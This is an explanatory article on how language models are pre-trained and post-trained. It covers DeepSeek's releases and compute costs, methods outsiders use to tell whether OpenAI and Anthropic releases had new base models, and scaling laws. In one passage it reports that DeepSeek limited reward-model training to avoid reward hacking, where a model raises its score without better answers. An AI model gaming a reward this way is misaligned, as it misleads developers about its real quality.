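# New base models and post-training updates: what a "new pre-train" claim means for AI capability and safety testing

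## What is a base model, and what is done to it afterwards?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one in two broad steps. In pre-training, usually the largest training run, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The result is the base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it answers questions, follows instructions, refuses some requests, reasons at length and uses tools. ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models with software around them.

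When a company announces a new model, it may have trained a new base from scratch (a "new pre-train"), reworked a year-old base, or left the network as it was and changed only the software. This affects how large a jump in ability to expect and how far the previous model's safety tests still apply. Most leading developers publish little about which of these they did. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download, names the base behind each model in its technical reports and, in several cases, gives the computing time.

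### Tokens and pre-training

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Given the start of a passage, the network calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, start out random. During pre-training, for every position in every document, software compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token is already in the text.

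The corpus for V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contained 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Each update of the weights used up to 75.5 million tokens, so there were more than 420,000 updates.

A base model may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, as on an exam sheet, because its training text contains both kinds of continuation. It already has much of the knowledge and skill it needs, but it does not consistently use them when asked.

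### Log-perplexity

The standard measure of a base model is its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the recipe. Look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. The text should be held out, meaning that the model did not train on it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

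log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Take the sentence "Rain fell all night", count each word as one token, and suppose that two models give these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Model A: p | −ln p | Model B: p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| fell | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| all | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| night | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
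| Average | | 1.38 | | 1.08 |

Model B is the better predictor, so its log-perplexity is lower. Raising *e* to the power of the log-perplexity gives the plain perplexity, about 4.0 for Model A and 2.9 for Model B. On average, Model A is as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among four tokens. More than half of Model A's loss comes from the single word "Rain", because the text before it gives almost no help in predicting it. Real text always contains words like this, so no model can reach zero loss on it, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

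Two models' log-perplexity values are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and both models split it into tokens in the same way. OpenAI, which published values for its own base models in the 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also notes that writing out its reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable but does not lower its log-perplexity. The measure describes the base model and does not reflect most of what is done to it afterwards.

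### From base model to product

Before any assistant training, developers often continue next-token prediction on a narrower selection of data, such as code or long documents. This is called mid-training, or continued pre-training. Developers often use it to lengthen the context, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. They can also change the network's architecture at this point, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The older network compared each token with all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. DeepSeek added a small component that selects 2,048 of those earlier tokens, so that each token is compared only with them. It froze the rest of the network and trained this component on 2.1 billion tokens to match the old attention pattern. Then it trained the whole network on another 943.7 billion tokens.

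Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developer collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from far less data than in pre-training. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples, each showing a conversational train of thought.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 that went straight from the base model to this stage without fine-tuning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked mathematics answers against the known result and code against a set of tests. Each answer then received an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a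 right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, within limits on how far one update can go. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't show how to improve.

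For the many tasks without such a checker, R1's developers used reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as human raters would. They used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. In the simple form, a large model writes answers and a smaller one learns to reproduce them. V4 uses a more elaborate form, on-policy distillation: the student writes its own text, and training pulls its probabilities at each token towards those a teacher would have given. With several teachers the quantity to minimise is

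L = Σ wᵢ · D_KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities lie (zero if they are identical) and wᵢ is the importance of each teacher.

The last layer is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions without changing its weights. When DeepSeek tested V4 on programming tasks, the harness supplied a command line and a file editor and allowed up to 500 steps. Small choices in the harness can change how the model behaves. V4 can keep its earlier reasoning through a long tool-using task, but DeepSeek warns that this feature may not be triggered if the harness passes tool results to the model as if they were user messages.

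According to Raschka, pre-training supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. This is a fair first approximation, though researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only gives access to existing abilities.

### Five kinds of release, and what they cost

A release can therefore be a new pre-train, mid-training of an old base, new post-training of the same base, a smaller distilled model, or a changed harness or reasoning budget around the same weights. DeepSeek's releases cover the four kinds that involve training:

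| Model | Starting point | Main change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | New network | Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | New pre-train |
| R1 (January 2025) | V3 base | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | New post-training |
| R1-Distill (six models, January 2025) | Qwen and Llama models | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | Distillation |
| V3.1 (2025) | V3 base | 839 billion further tokens | Mid-training |
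| V3.2 (December 2025) | V3.1-Terminus base | 946 billion further tokens | Mid-training |
| V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | New networks | Pre-training on 32 and 33 trillion tokens | New pre-train |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | New network | Pre-training on 45 trillion tokens | New pre-train |

Pre-training is the most expensive stage of building a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that pre-training V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or just under two months on a cluster of 2,048. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.3 million. This figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so it covers only one successful run by a company that already knew how to do it. Context extension and post-training brought V3's total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares that total with the 30.84 million GPU-hours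 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable model from the same year, on better chips. It also mentions that some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

V3 and V4 are both mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, called the active parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, V4-Pro has 49 billion and V4-Flash has 13 billion. By this measure, V4-Pro's pre-training used about three times as much compute as V3's. V4-Flash's used about three quarters as much as V3's, so a new pre-train can use less compute than an earlier one.

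Mid-training takes less compute than pre-training, but still a substantial amount. To make V3.1, DeepSeek trained the V3 base on another 630 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000 and 209 billion at 128,000. The total is under 6% of V3's corpus, but long passages take more compute per token. V3's own context extension used about 126 billion tokens, going by the ratios on V3.1's model card, and took 119,000 chip hours. At the same rate, V3.1 would have needed somewhat under 800,000 chip hours, or nearly 30% of the original run, though this extrapolation could be well off.

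New post-training of the same base can be very cheap. R1 and R1-Zero together took 147,000 chip hours, including 5,000 to prepare fine-tuning data, and cost $294,000, or 5.5% of the cost of the base. The two runs lasted about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, less than twelve days in total. These figures exclude trial runs on a smaller model.

Post-training's share of compute is growing, however. V3's post-training used 5,000 GPU hours, 0.2% as many as its pre-training. That figure understates the compute involved, because DeepSeek distilled part of V3's reasoning from an R1-series model whose training is counted separately. For V3.2, a year later, DeepSeek reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of that used for pre-training. If the comparison is with V3's original run, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU hours.

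DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, with only two or three passes over the 800,000 samples. Its cost table for R1 has no entry for them.

Changing a model's harness or reasoning budget requires no training, and any extra computation happens when the model is used. V4 offers three levels of reasoning effort. In its own tests, DeepSeek gave the quickest level a context of 8,000 tokens and the most thorough 384,000, along with an added instruction to leave no assumption unchecked. Users can switch between the levels, but the levels are partly a product of post-training, because DeepSeek created them by training specialist models with different penalties for length.

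### Where the stages run together

In practice, training doesn't always follow the stages above so neatly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that algorithmic progress "can blur the distinction between training phases", but maintains that creating a model can still be separated from the later work of drawing out its abilities. DeepSeek's reports support both points.

DeepSeek drew the end of pre-training in different places for V3 and V4. Its accounts for V3 list context extension separately, after pre-training. For V4, the training passages grow from 4,000 to a million tokens within what DeepSeek describes as a single pre-training run. DeepSeek also added agentic data, which is material for multi-step work with tools, during mid-training, so V4's base model had been trained on such material before post-training began. A comparison of the two base models therefore doesn't isolate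 the effect of training on different amounts of general text.

Output from finished models also ends up in the training data for new ones. R1 was built on the V3 base, and the released version of V3 learned some of its reasoning from the R1 series. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of several domains, then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. People also post older models' answers on the web, and these end up in new corpora. V4's developers filtered out mass-produced, templated pages to avoid the degradation that can occur when models train on model output, but such a filter will probably let through a single good answer on a forum. A new pre-train may therefore pick up some of its predecessors' behaviour from the data, even if it shares no weights with them.

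On-policy distillation also makes it harder to say how much reinforcement learning a model has received. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled them all into one student model. The distillation replaced the stage in which V3.2 had undergone reinforcement learning on all kinds of task together. Most of the reinforcement learning for V4 was therefore applied to the specialists rather than to the final model.

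Whatever the developer calls the stages, training either started from an existing set of weights or it did not. If it did, one can ask how many more tokens the model was trained on.

### Why version numbers do not settle it

People often assume that a whole number in a model's name means a new base and a decimal means an update. DeepSeek's names roughly followed this pattern for a while. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, everything the company released between V3 and V4 kept V3's design. R1 was an exception to the naming pattern, because it had a new name but used an existing base.

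V4.1-Flash broke the pattern. DeepSeek (2026) introduced it in September as the smallest member of a "new architecture family", and according to its model card, DeepSeek trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the network took in images from the start of pre-training and has 552 billion parameters in its main part, compared with 284 billion for V4-Flash. DeepSeek had made V3.1, also a ".1" release, by training the old V3 base on 839 billion more tokens, less than a fiftieth of the number used for V4.1-Flash.

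Family names can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was trained on data from R1's pipeline, but it started from the weights of a Llama model that Meta had already post-trained. Companies choose such names to show where a product fits in their range, and outsiders who try to infer a model's training history from them end up in disputes like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

A "new base model" may be an old base model that was trained further, although a reader who saw the phrase in a press release would take it to mean a new pre-train. DeepSeek compared the experimental version of V3.2 with V3.1-Terminus after giving both the same post-training. Their scores closely matched, and DeepSeek concluded that the "new base model" performed on a par with the old one. It had made the new base by adding sparse attention to the old one and training it on 946 billion more tokens.

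## Which recent releases had a new base model, and how can outsiders tell?

DeepSeek names the base model behind each of its models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't, and nobody outside those companies can inspect the weights. The public learns about their base models from the developers' own statements, press reports and leaks, and once a few outlets have repeated a claim, it is easy to lose track of which of these it came from. Outsiders can also infer something about how a model was made by questioning it. Such tests are fairly good at showing that the training data changed, but much worse at showing whether a developer started again from random weights.

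### What the developers have said

Google has made the clearest statement. In the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, it says the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. That rules out mid-training of an old base, though Google could still have trained the model on older models' output.

In February 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as a step forward in scaling up pre-training, and few people doubt that it had a new base. The company has been vaguer since. When it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its vice president of research for training, Aidan Clark, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had made improvements across the board, including in pre-training, but declined to specify the methods. Google's researchers had also spoken of improvements in pre-training when they released Gemini 3 Pro, but it was the model card that settled whether Gemini had a new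 base. Neither company's remarks are enough on their own, because a developer that mid-trains an old base on better data could reasonably call that an improvement in pre-training.

OpenAI described the next two releases by their abilities. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI then called GPT-5.4 its first mainline reasoning model to integrate the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. These descriptions fit almost any training history. For example, DeepSeek used distillation to combine the abilities of more than ten specialist models in V4, and OpenAI could have done something similar on an old base or a new one.

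The public claims about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, concern scale. It was the company's first model to use more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas for training, and the first that earlier models played a substantial part in training, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian-language launch report. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But a company can use a cluster for pre-training, reinforcement learning or both, so the size of the cluster doesn't establish that Astra had a new base model.

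After withholding GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). That month it also published a chart of its base models' log-perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi takes the chart to show that OpenAI's base models improved enormously between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and that an unreleased internal model is better still. An improvement that large would be hard to explain without at least one new base model between the two, but that could have been GPT-5.5's.

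Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a new general-purpose model, but that description doesn't show whether its base model was new. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pre-training loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time on the curve, which confirms that Anthropic's base models have kept improving. But falling loss alone doesn't show whether the company trained a base model from scratch or trained an old one further.

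### Where the GPT-5.5 claim came from

People who discuss new pre-trains cite GPT-5.5 more than any other release, and often call it OpenAI's "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5". The evidence is much stronger for some parts of that description than for others.

In March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the company had finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in a few weeks. This account is second-hand, since The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays it from The Information.

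Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then discussed Spud on the record in Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, calling it "a new pre-train" that understands instructions and context better. In its own words, the newsletter also describes Spud as a "massive new base model". One person who heard Brockman remembered him saying, more loosely, that he *thinks of* Spud as a new pre-train, and wondered whether he meant an old base model with an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. That is possible, but Altman's memo makes it more likely that Spud has a new base model.

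OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the model with GPT-5.4 on speed, price and benchmarks but doesn't mention a new or retrained base. The closest it comes is a statement that OpenAI co-designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 linked chips, and both trained and serves the model on them. Co-design suggests that OpenAI chose the shape of the network to suit those racks. That is much easier with a new network than with an old one, so GPT-5.5 may have a new base, but this is an inference.

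The full phrase appears in both the headline and the text of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Although the outlet attributes many other claims in the article to OpenAI, it doesn't attribute this one.

So a named executive supports the claim that Spud was a new pre-train, but the claim that it was the first since GPT-4.5 comes from the press. Neither Brockman's quoted remarks nor the launch post contains it. It would mean that no flagship model in between had a new base, which may be true. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years before Spud. But OpenAI could have failed to train a much larger base and still trained a new one of about the same size.

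### Doug and Bel

The names Doug and Bel come from a leak. Before GPT-6 came out, an anonymous account called Leo (@synthwavedd) wrote that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed Bel, with more than 10 trillion total parameters, about the size of GPT-4.5. The account described Bel as the successor to Doug. It expected Doug to be the base for Astra and GPT-6 after further reinforcement learning, and Bel to be the base for the models after GPT-6. The Russian technology site iXBT reported this in *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров* and noted that the account had announced several release delays in advance. That record is some evidence that the account has a source inside the industry, but it is weak evidence for the parameter count, because someone who hears about launch dates may not know a model's size.

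Bel could be GPT-6.2 Astra or the unreleased model on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI had time to train another base model, since gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 and cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a per-token price for GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra, and a company that had just moved to a much larger network would be more likely to raise its price. Both pieces of evidence are weak, and OpenAI has not confirmed either codename in its launch announcements for the two models.

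### Quizzes on dated facts

A model without web access has no information about events after its training data ends. An analyst can therefore write questions about events from each month and look for the point where the model's accuracy falls to chance. One outside analyst built such a quiz from Wikipedia's lists of daily events, with eight possible answers to each question, so guessing scores 12.5% on average. The method is fairly coarse. With 30 questions a month, a model whose true accuracy is 60% could score anywhere from about 42% to 78%. Accuracy also falls gradually, because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data has less about the last months before its cutoff.

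In that quiz, the GPT-5.6 models' knowledge ended around late February 2026, and that of every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards ended around late December 2025. The analyst guessed that GPT-5.6 has a different base model from GPT-5.5, and that those Claude models all come from one training run.

Both guesses are reasonable, but other training histories would produce the same results. Mid-training an existing base on recent text moves its end date later, and two different bases can have the same end date because they share a corpus. DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, for instance, are separate networks, but a quiz on dated facts can't distinguish them if their corpora end in the same month.

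Developers' published cutoffs can be even less informative. Anthropic gives a cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, but in the quiz the model seemed to know nothing beyond about January. The analyst found the same gap when asking about software package versions. The later date may refer to material that Anthropic used only in post-training.

### Forgetting curves

Asking models about older events can reveal more than the end date of their training data. In one version of this test, researchers ask models when various people died and plot accuracy by month of death. The resulting "forgetting curve" has peaks and dips, and the same dip in two releases' curves is a clue that they share training data.

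GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 appear to share a dip in coverage of late 2023. Analysts interpret it as the boundary between the original corpus, which thins out near its end as any corpus does, and a later round of mid-training that covers the first half of 2024. GPT-5.2 lacks this dip but has a deeper one between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

The shape of the curve is more informative than its height. Some GPT-4-era models score better overall than GPT-5-era ones, but this could reflect how readily each model gives a date. That tendency can distort the shape too. A model that answers as if it were mid-2024 may describe someone as alive even though the obituary was in its training data. A dip in 2025 would then reflect post-training rather than a gap in the base model's knowledge. The curve also shares a weakness with the quiz. Because it reflects the training data, two separate base models trained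 on the same corpus could produce similar curves.

### Tokenizers

A new tokenizer suggests a new base model. A network learns a separate set of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If the developer changes the vocabulary, many of those numbers no longer correspond to any token, and the network has to relearn much of what it learned about combining tokens. Developers can put a new tokenizer into an old network and train it further, but they usually change tokenizers when they train a new base. Outsiders can easily detect the change by sending the same text to both models and comparing the number of tokens billed. OpenAI moved from the cl100k vocabulary to the larger o200k with GPT-4o, which is good evidence that GPT-4o did not share GPT-4's base.

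An unchanged tokenizer is weak evidence that a release reuses an earlier base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced when he published MAI-2's log-perplexity that the model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, but the two companies trained their base models separately.

A tokenizer can also reveal something about the data. Developers usually build a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects how much code, or how much of each language, the sample contained. Data mixture inference uses that order to estimate the proportions. The estimates describe the text that the developer used to build the tokenizer, which may be years older than the corpus for the latest base model.

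### Niche facts, price and speed

A model can't work out obscure facts, such as the birthplace of a minor official, from general principles. It has to store them, and a larger model can store more. An analyst can test open models of known size on such facts, fit a curve to their scores, and use it to estimate a closed model's size from its score. A big jump in score between two releases suggests a larger base model, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code teaches few facts of this kind. However, differences in training data distort the estimate. If a developer filters out the kind of pages that mention minor officials, its model will look smaller than it is.

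Prices are a similar clue, since larger networks cost more to run. GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. But prices include a profit margin, and companies cut them to compete or because their software has improved.

GPT-5.5 generates each token as quickly as GPT-5.4, which could mislead an observer into thinking the two networks are the same size. OpenAI attributes the matching speed to a redesign of the whole serving system, including new rules for dividing work among the cores within each chip, which raised token generation speed by over 20%.

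### Statistical tests of provenance

When model weights are public, outsiders can test fairly directly whether one network descends from another with the same layout. If the two started from separate random weights, the neurons in one don't correspond to particular neurons in the other, so shuffling the neurons' order makes no systematic difference to how similar the networks look. If one descends from the other, the original order gives a much closer match than a shuffled one. If none of 999 random shuffles matches as well as the original order, the p-value against independent origins is 1 in 1,000.

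Outsiders can see only the outputs of a closed model. An analyst gives the same prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and several unrelated control models, then counts how often the child chooses the same next token as each of the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the child agrees with the parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a 14-point gap.

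Two models' outputs can be similar for reasons other than shared weights or chance. Distillation makes a student's outputs resemble its teacher's, and so does training on a corpus full of the older model's answers. In one outside test, Claude Sonnet 5 regularly identified itself as GPT-4, presumably because its training text contained conversations with GPT-4. Heavy post-training can also make a model look unrelated to the older one it descends from. The natural comparison would be with the original base model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their frontier base models to the public.

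### Working through the GPT-5 series

The run of releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 is a good case for these methods because the sources disagree about it. OpenAI's published cutoffs and launch prices are a starting point:

| Model | Stated end of training data | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 30 September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 |
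| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | $5 / $30 |

If The Next Web's headline is right, OpenAI did not train a new base model for any of the first four. In the usual version of this account, all four share one base, probably GPT-4o's.

Some outside analysts suspect that GPT-5.2 had a new base model. Its stated data cutoff moved forward by eleven months, its price rose by 40%, and the late-2023 dip in the forgetting curve disappeared. Clark's remark about pre-training concerned the same release. The analysts also note that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to run on servers with up to 640 GB of chip memory, and that by December 2025 it may have had enough newer servers, with about 1,400 GB, to offer a larger model. They admit that each of these arguments is weak on its own. Mid-training the old base on a large amount of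 newer text would also move the cutoff and could fill in the dip, and the price may have risen for commercial reasons.

Press reports from that December describe two OpenAI pre-training efforts, codenamed Shallotpeat and Garlic. Outsiders can only guess which release they fed into. Garlic was reportedly still in development nine days before GPT-5.2 came out.

Almost a year later, OpenAI published a log-perplexity chart. On thezvi's reading, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with improvement beginning at GPT-5.3. Even if that reading is right, it does not establish that GPT-5.3 had a new base model or that GPT-5.2 lacked one.

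A new base model needn't have a lower loss than the one it replaces. OpenAI might have wanted a model that suited newer chips or was cheaper to run, just as DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with less compute than V3. The long flat stretch in the chart may also hide some progress. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change of tokenizer after GPT-4. Suppose a passage of code is 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token gives a total of 910 for the passage. A later model that predicts the passage equally well would have a loss of 910 / 950, or about 0.96 per token, and look worse. If its loss were 0.91 per token, its total loss on the passage would be 5% lower than GPT-4's, even though the chart would show no change.

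The drop at GPT-5.3 could be explained without a new base model. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes, and GPT-5.3 first appeared as a coding model. If OpenAI mid-trained the GPT-5.2 base on a lot of code, it would get better at predicting code, and the chart would show a lower value for the "base model". Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one source of the gains that pre-training still offers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI accepts a similar point about its oldest models, saying that GPT-2 and GPT-3's skill at predicting code is a poor proxy for their general ability because of what they were trained on.

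Spud is a less likely explanation for this first step. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's values. The lines meet in February 2026. According to gw, most of the acceleration fits what was already public about Spud, which Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Gw may be right about GPT-5.5 and later models, but GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February, before the March report that OpenAI had finished pre-training Spud. Developers sometimes release models from partly trained bases, so OpenAI could have built GPT-5.3 on an unfinished version of Spud. But an unfinished network costs as much to run as a finished one, and OpenAI sold GPT-5.3-Codex at GPT-5.2's price, well under half of what it later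 charged for GPT-5.5.

The simplest version of the press account is that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 all had the same base and differed only in post-training. If the drop at GPT-5.3 is real, that version is wrong. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artifact, and thezvi, who disagrees, reports that OpenAI admitted the held-out sample is small.

Two histories fit the rest of the evidence reasonably well. In one, OpenAI kept updating the GPT-4o base, first with newer text and then with more code, then replaced it with a new base for GPT-5.5. This would make "first fully retrained" literally true. In the other, OpenAI trained a new base of moderate size for GPT-5.2, mid-trained it for GPT-5.3 and perhaps again for GPT-5.4, and then trained a larger one for GPT-5.5. The missing dip in the forgetting curve makes the second history slightly more likely. A new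 pre-train at GPT-5.3 is possible but has less support, since neither the price nor the stated cutoff changed.

GPT-5.5 has a new base in all of these histories. It is probably not GPT-4.5 with more reinforcement learning, although the two models have similar log-perplexity. GPT-5.5's forgetting curve suggests that its original corpus runs to the end of 2024, which is probably too late for GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in February 2025. Brockman's description of Spud also suggests a new base.

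OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing the same series for ordinary prose, which would not reveal how it trains its models. Mid-training on code should leave the loss on prose roughly unchanged or slightly higher. If GPT-5.3's base also predicts prose much better than GPT-5.2's, extra training on code does not explain the improvement.

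## What does a better base model add to capability?

A better base model predicts text more accurately. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurate a model will be for a given amount of computation, but they are much worse at forecasting which new abilities will come with that accuracy. OpenAI's log-perplexity chart is the best public evidence on what a better base model adds to capability, because it covers four years of the company's base models on one test. It does not establish which of the GPT-5 releases had a new base.

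### Scaling laws

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, they fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss (log-perplexity), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data.

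Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts for *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* and got different constants:

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting procedure had stopped before it reached the best values. The correction matters most for the balance between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated that balance in two other ways, and they recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their published constants imply several times as many tokens, while the corrected constants agree with the recommendation.

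Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the compute pays for about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens. The corrected formula then gives:

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
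| Penalty for finite size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 | 0.0366 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.0752 | 0.0493 | 0.0324 |
| Loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or less than 3% (the original constants would give 0.072). The second lowers it by only 0.035. Each step removes about a third of the remaining gap to E, so each takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by about two thirds as much.

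The formula is now mostly of historical interest. It minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model, which is one reason developers now train smaller networks on far more text. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. The formula's constants are also specific to one network design and one training corpus, and developers have since improved on both.

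Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data from the gains from better training recipes. They took a public recipe and a public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with combinations of them. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny, trained with at most 10^19 arithmetic operations, about 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla, so the ratio may be quite different at the frontier.

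Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because a model trained on text that resembles the test has an advantage. They instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. OpenAI's chart has the same problem, since the company has surely changed its training data many times since 2022.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

OpenAI published values for 13 models in November 2026, all measured on held-out code from its own codebase. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, linked several levels to abilities that appeared around them:

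| Base model | Log-perplexity | Plain perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Several 2026 models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
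| Unreleased internal model | below GPT-6.2 Astra | | None given |
| Forecast, not yet a named model | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities of an unknown kind |

Pachocki gives the log-perplexity of the model that produced the mathematical results but doesn't name the model. gw guesses from the chart's labels that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pre-training run.

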